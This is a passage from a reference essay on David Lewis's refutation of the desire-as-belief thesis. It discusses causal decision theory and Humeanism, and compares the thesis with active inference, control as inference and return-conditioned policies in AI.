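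The original thesis fails even without invariance. On the scale just described, a proposition that is certain has a value of 0, and that value is an average of the values of everything that might be true. Credences are never negative, so if they equal the values, every value in the average must be 0. Stefánsson and Bradley also refute a class of versions of the thesis without assuming invariance.

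A more promising option is causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how far an act would bring them about instead of by how strongly it indicates them. After the doctor's remark, the infection is bacterial with probability 2/3, and the drug has no influence on what caused it. So if receiving the drug is worth 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't, its causal value is 2/3, which equals P(A°). When she learns that she received the drug, both the value and P(A°) fall to 1/2. The thesis therefore holds even though invariance fails, at least in this example.

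Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice. As Hájek and Pettit explain, he used evidential decision theory here because he wanted a measure of how desirable a state of affairs is, and winning a million is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to win it. The probability of 2/3 is relevant to whether giving her the drug would help, and 1/2 to whether she should be pleased to hear that she has had it. An anti-Humean who cares mainly about what moves people to act may reasonably prefer the 2/3. Whether the escape works in general depends on how one formulates causal decision theory, and philosophers disagree about that.

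### Any values with any credences

Junker and colleagues quote Lewis's summary of his own view: "Any values can go with any credences". Decision theory puts almost no limit on the values an agent assigns to fully specific possibilities, whatever the agent believes. The woman may be certain that the antibiotic would cure her and still prefer to stay ill, which is strange but not inconsistent. Beliefs do constrain the values of broader propositions. The value of gambling, for example, depends partly on the odds.

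The proof doesn't establish this sentence. It rules out one way in which credences could fix values, but Lewis left open another, Desire by Necessity. The proof also doesn't show that beliefs never move anyone. A person may hold that certain moral beliefs sometimes motivate without equating desire with credence for every proposition. Lewis said in 1988 that he was defending Humeanism only "against one sort of opponent". The result is still useful to Humeans because it shows that a match between desires and beliefs about a fixed kind of goodness would not survive ordinary learning. Anyone who claims such a match therefore has to say which part of decision theory to change.

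### Expecting an outcome instead of judging it good

The frameworks that represent goals as probabilities have no notion of goodness, so Lewis's proof doesn't apply to them as it stands. The comparison below is original to this reference except where a source is cited.

The nearest equivalent of the thesis Lewis refutes would be V(A) = P(A), on which an agent wants an outcome to the degree that it expects it. This is easier to refute than the original. Learning A raises P(A) to 1, so the agent would fully want whatever it knew to be the case. The equation also breaks the averaging rule, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add instead of averaging. Suppose payoffs of 4 and 0 each have a probability of 0.25. Each would then have a value of 0.25, so the averaging rule would give "4 or 0" a value of 0.25, but its probability is 0.5.

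The version of active inference that has only predictions avoids such results by giving up conditionalization. An agent that keeps predicting a raised arm while its arm hangs down discards each Bayesian update. Junker and colleagues mention an alternative, a prediction so precise that no error can revise it. In Lewis's terms, an agent with such a prediction is certain, and conditionalization can't change a credence of 1. The agent then resembles the opinionated agents among the trivial exceptions, and it can't learn to avoid contaminated water. Lewis thought that rational agents can't give up Bayesian updating. That requirement doesn't apply to reflexes, so giving up updating seems acceptable in an account of moving an arm but a serious drawback in a theory of the whole mind.

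An agent with a preference distribution keeps conditionalization but violates the assumption of a single probability function. Its forecasts and preferences are separate distributions, and evidence updates only the forecasts. Lewis's equation needs the same function for ordinary facts and for A°, so the proof doesn't apply to this agent, for the same reason that it doesn't apply to a Humean agent. If the agent learns its preferences by counting the outcomes it sees, invariance fails instead, or at least its equivalent for kinds of outcome, because seeing an outcome strengthens the preference for it.

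Control as inference and success conditioning fit the formula V(A) = P(Good | A), with an invented success event in place of Good, so they have the mathematical form of the anti-Humean view that Lewis didn't try to refute. The resemblance is fairly superficial, because a designer can stipulate any values between 0 and 1 as the probabilities of an invented event, and another designer could stipulate different ones. Campbell similarly distinguishes the claim that one Good serves all rational agents from the claim that each agent has its own. Only the first claim conflicts with Lewis's remark about values and credences.

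Lewis's proof does not apply to a return-conditioned policy, because the policy has no V. The policy also conditions on a target return that a user typed in, whereas Lewis's agent conditions on what it has learned. With a target of 4, the policy acts as if a win were certain, though half of its gambles lose. A Bayesian who had learned that the return would be 4 would have no rule for what to believe after a loss, because conditionalization is undefined for evidence with probability 0.
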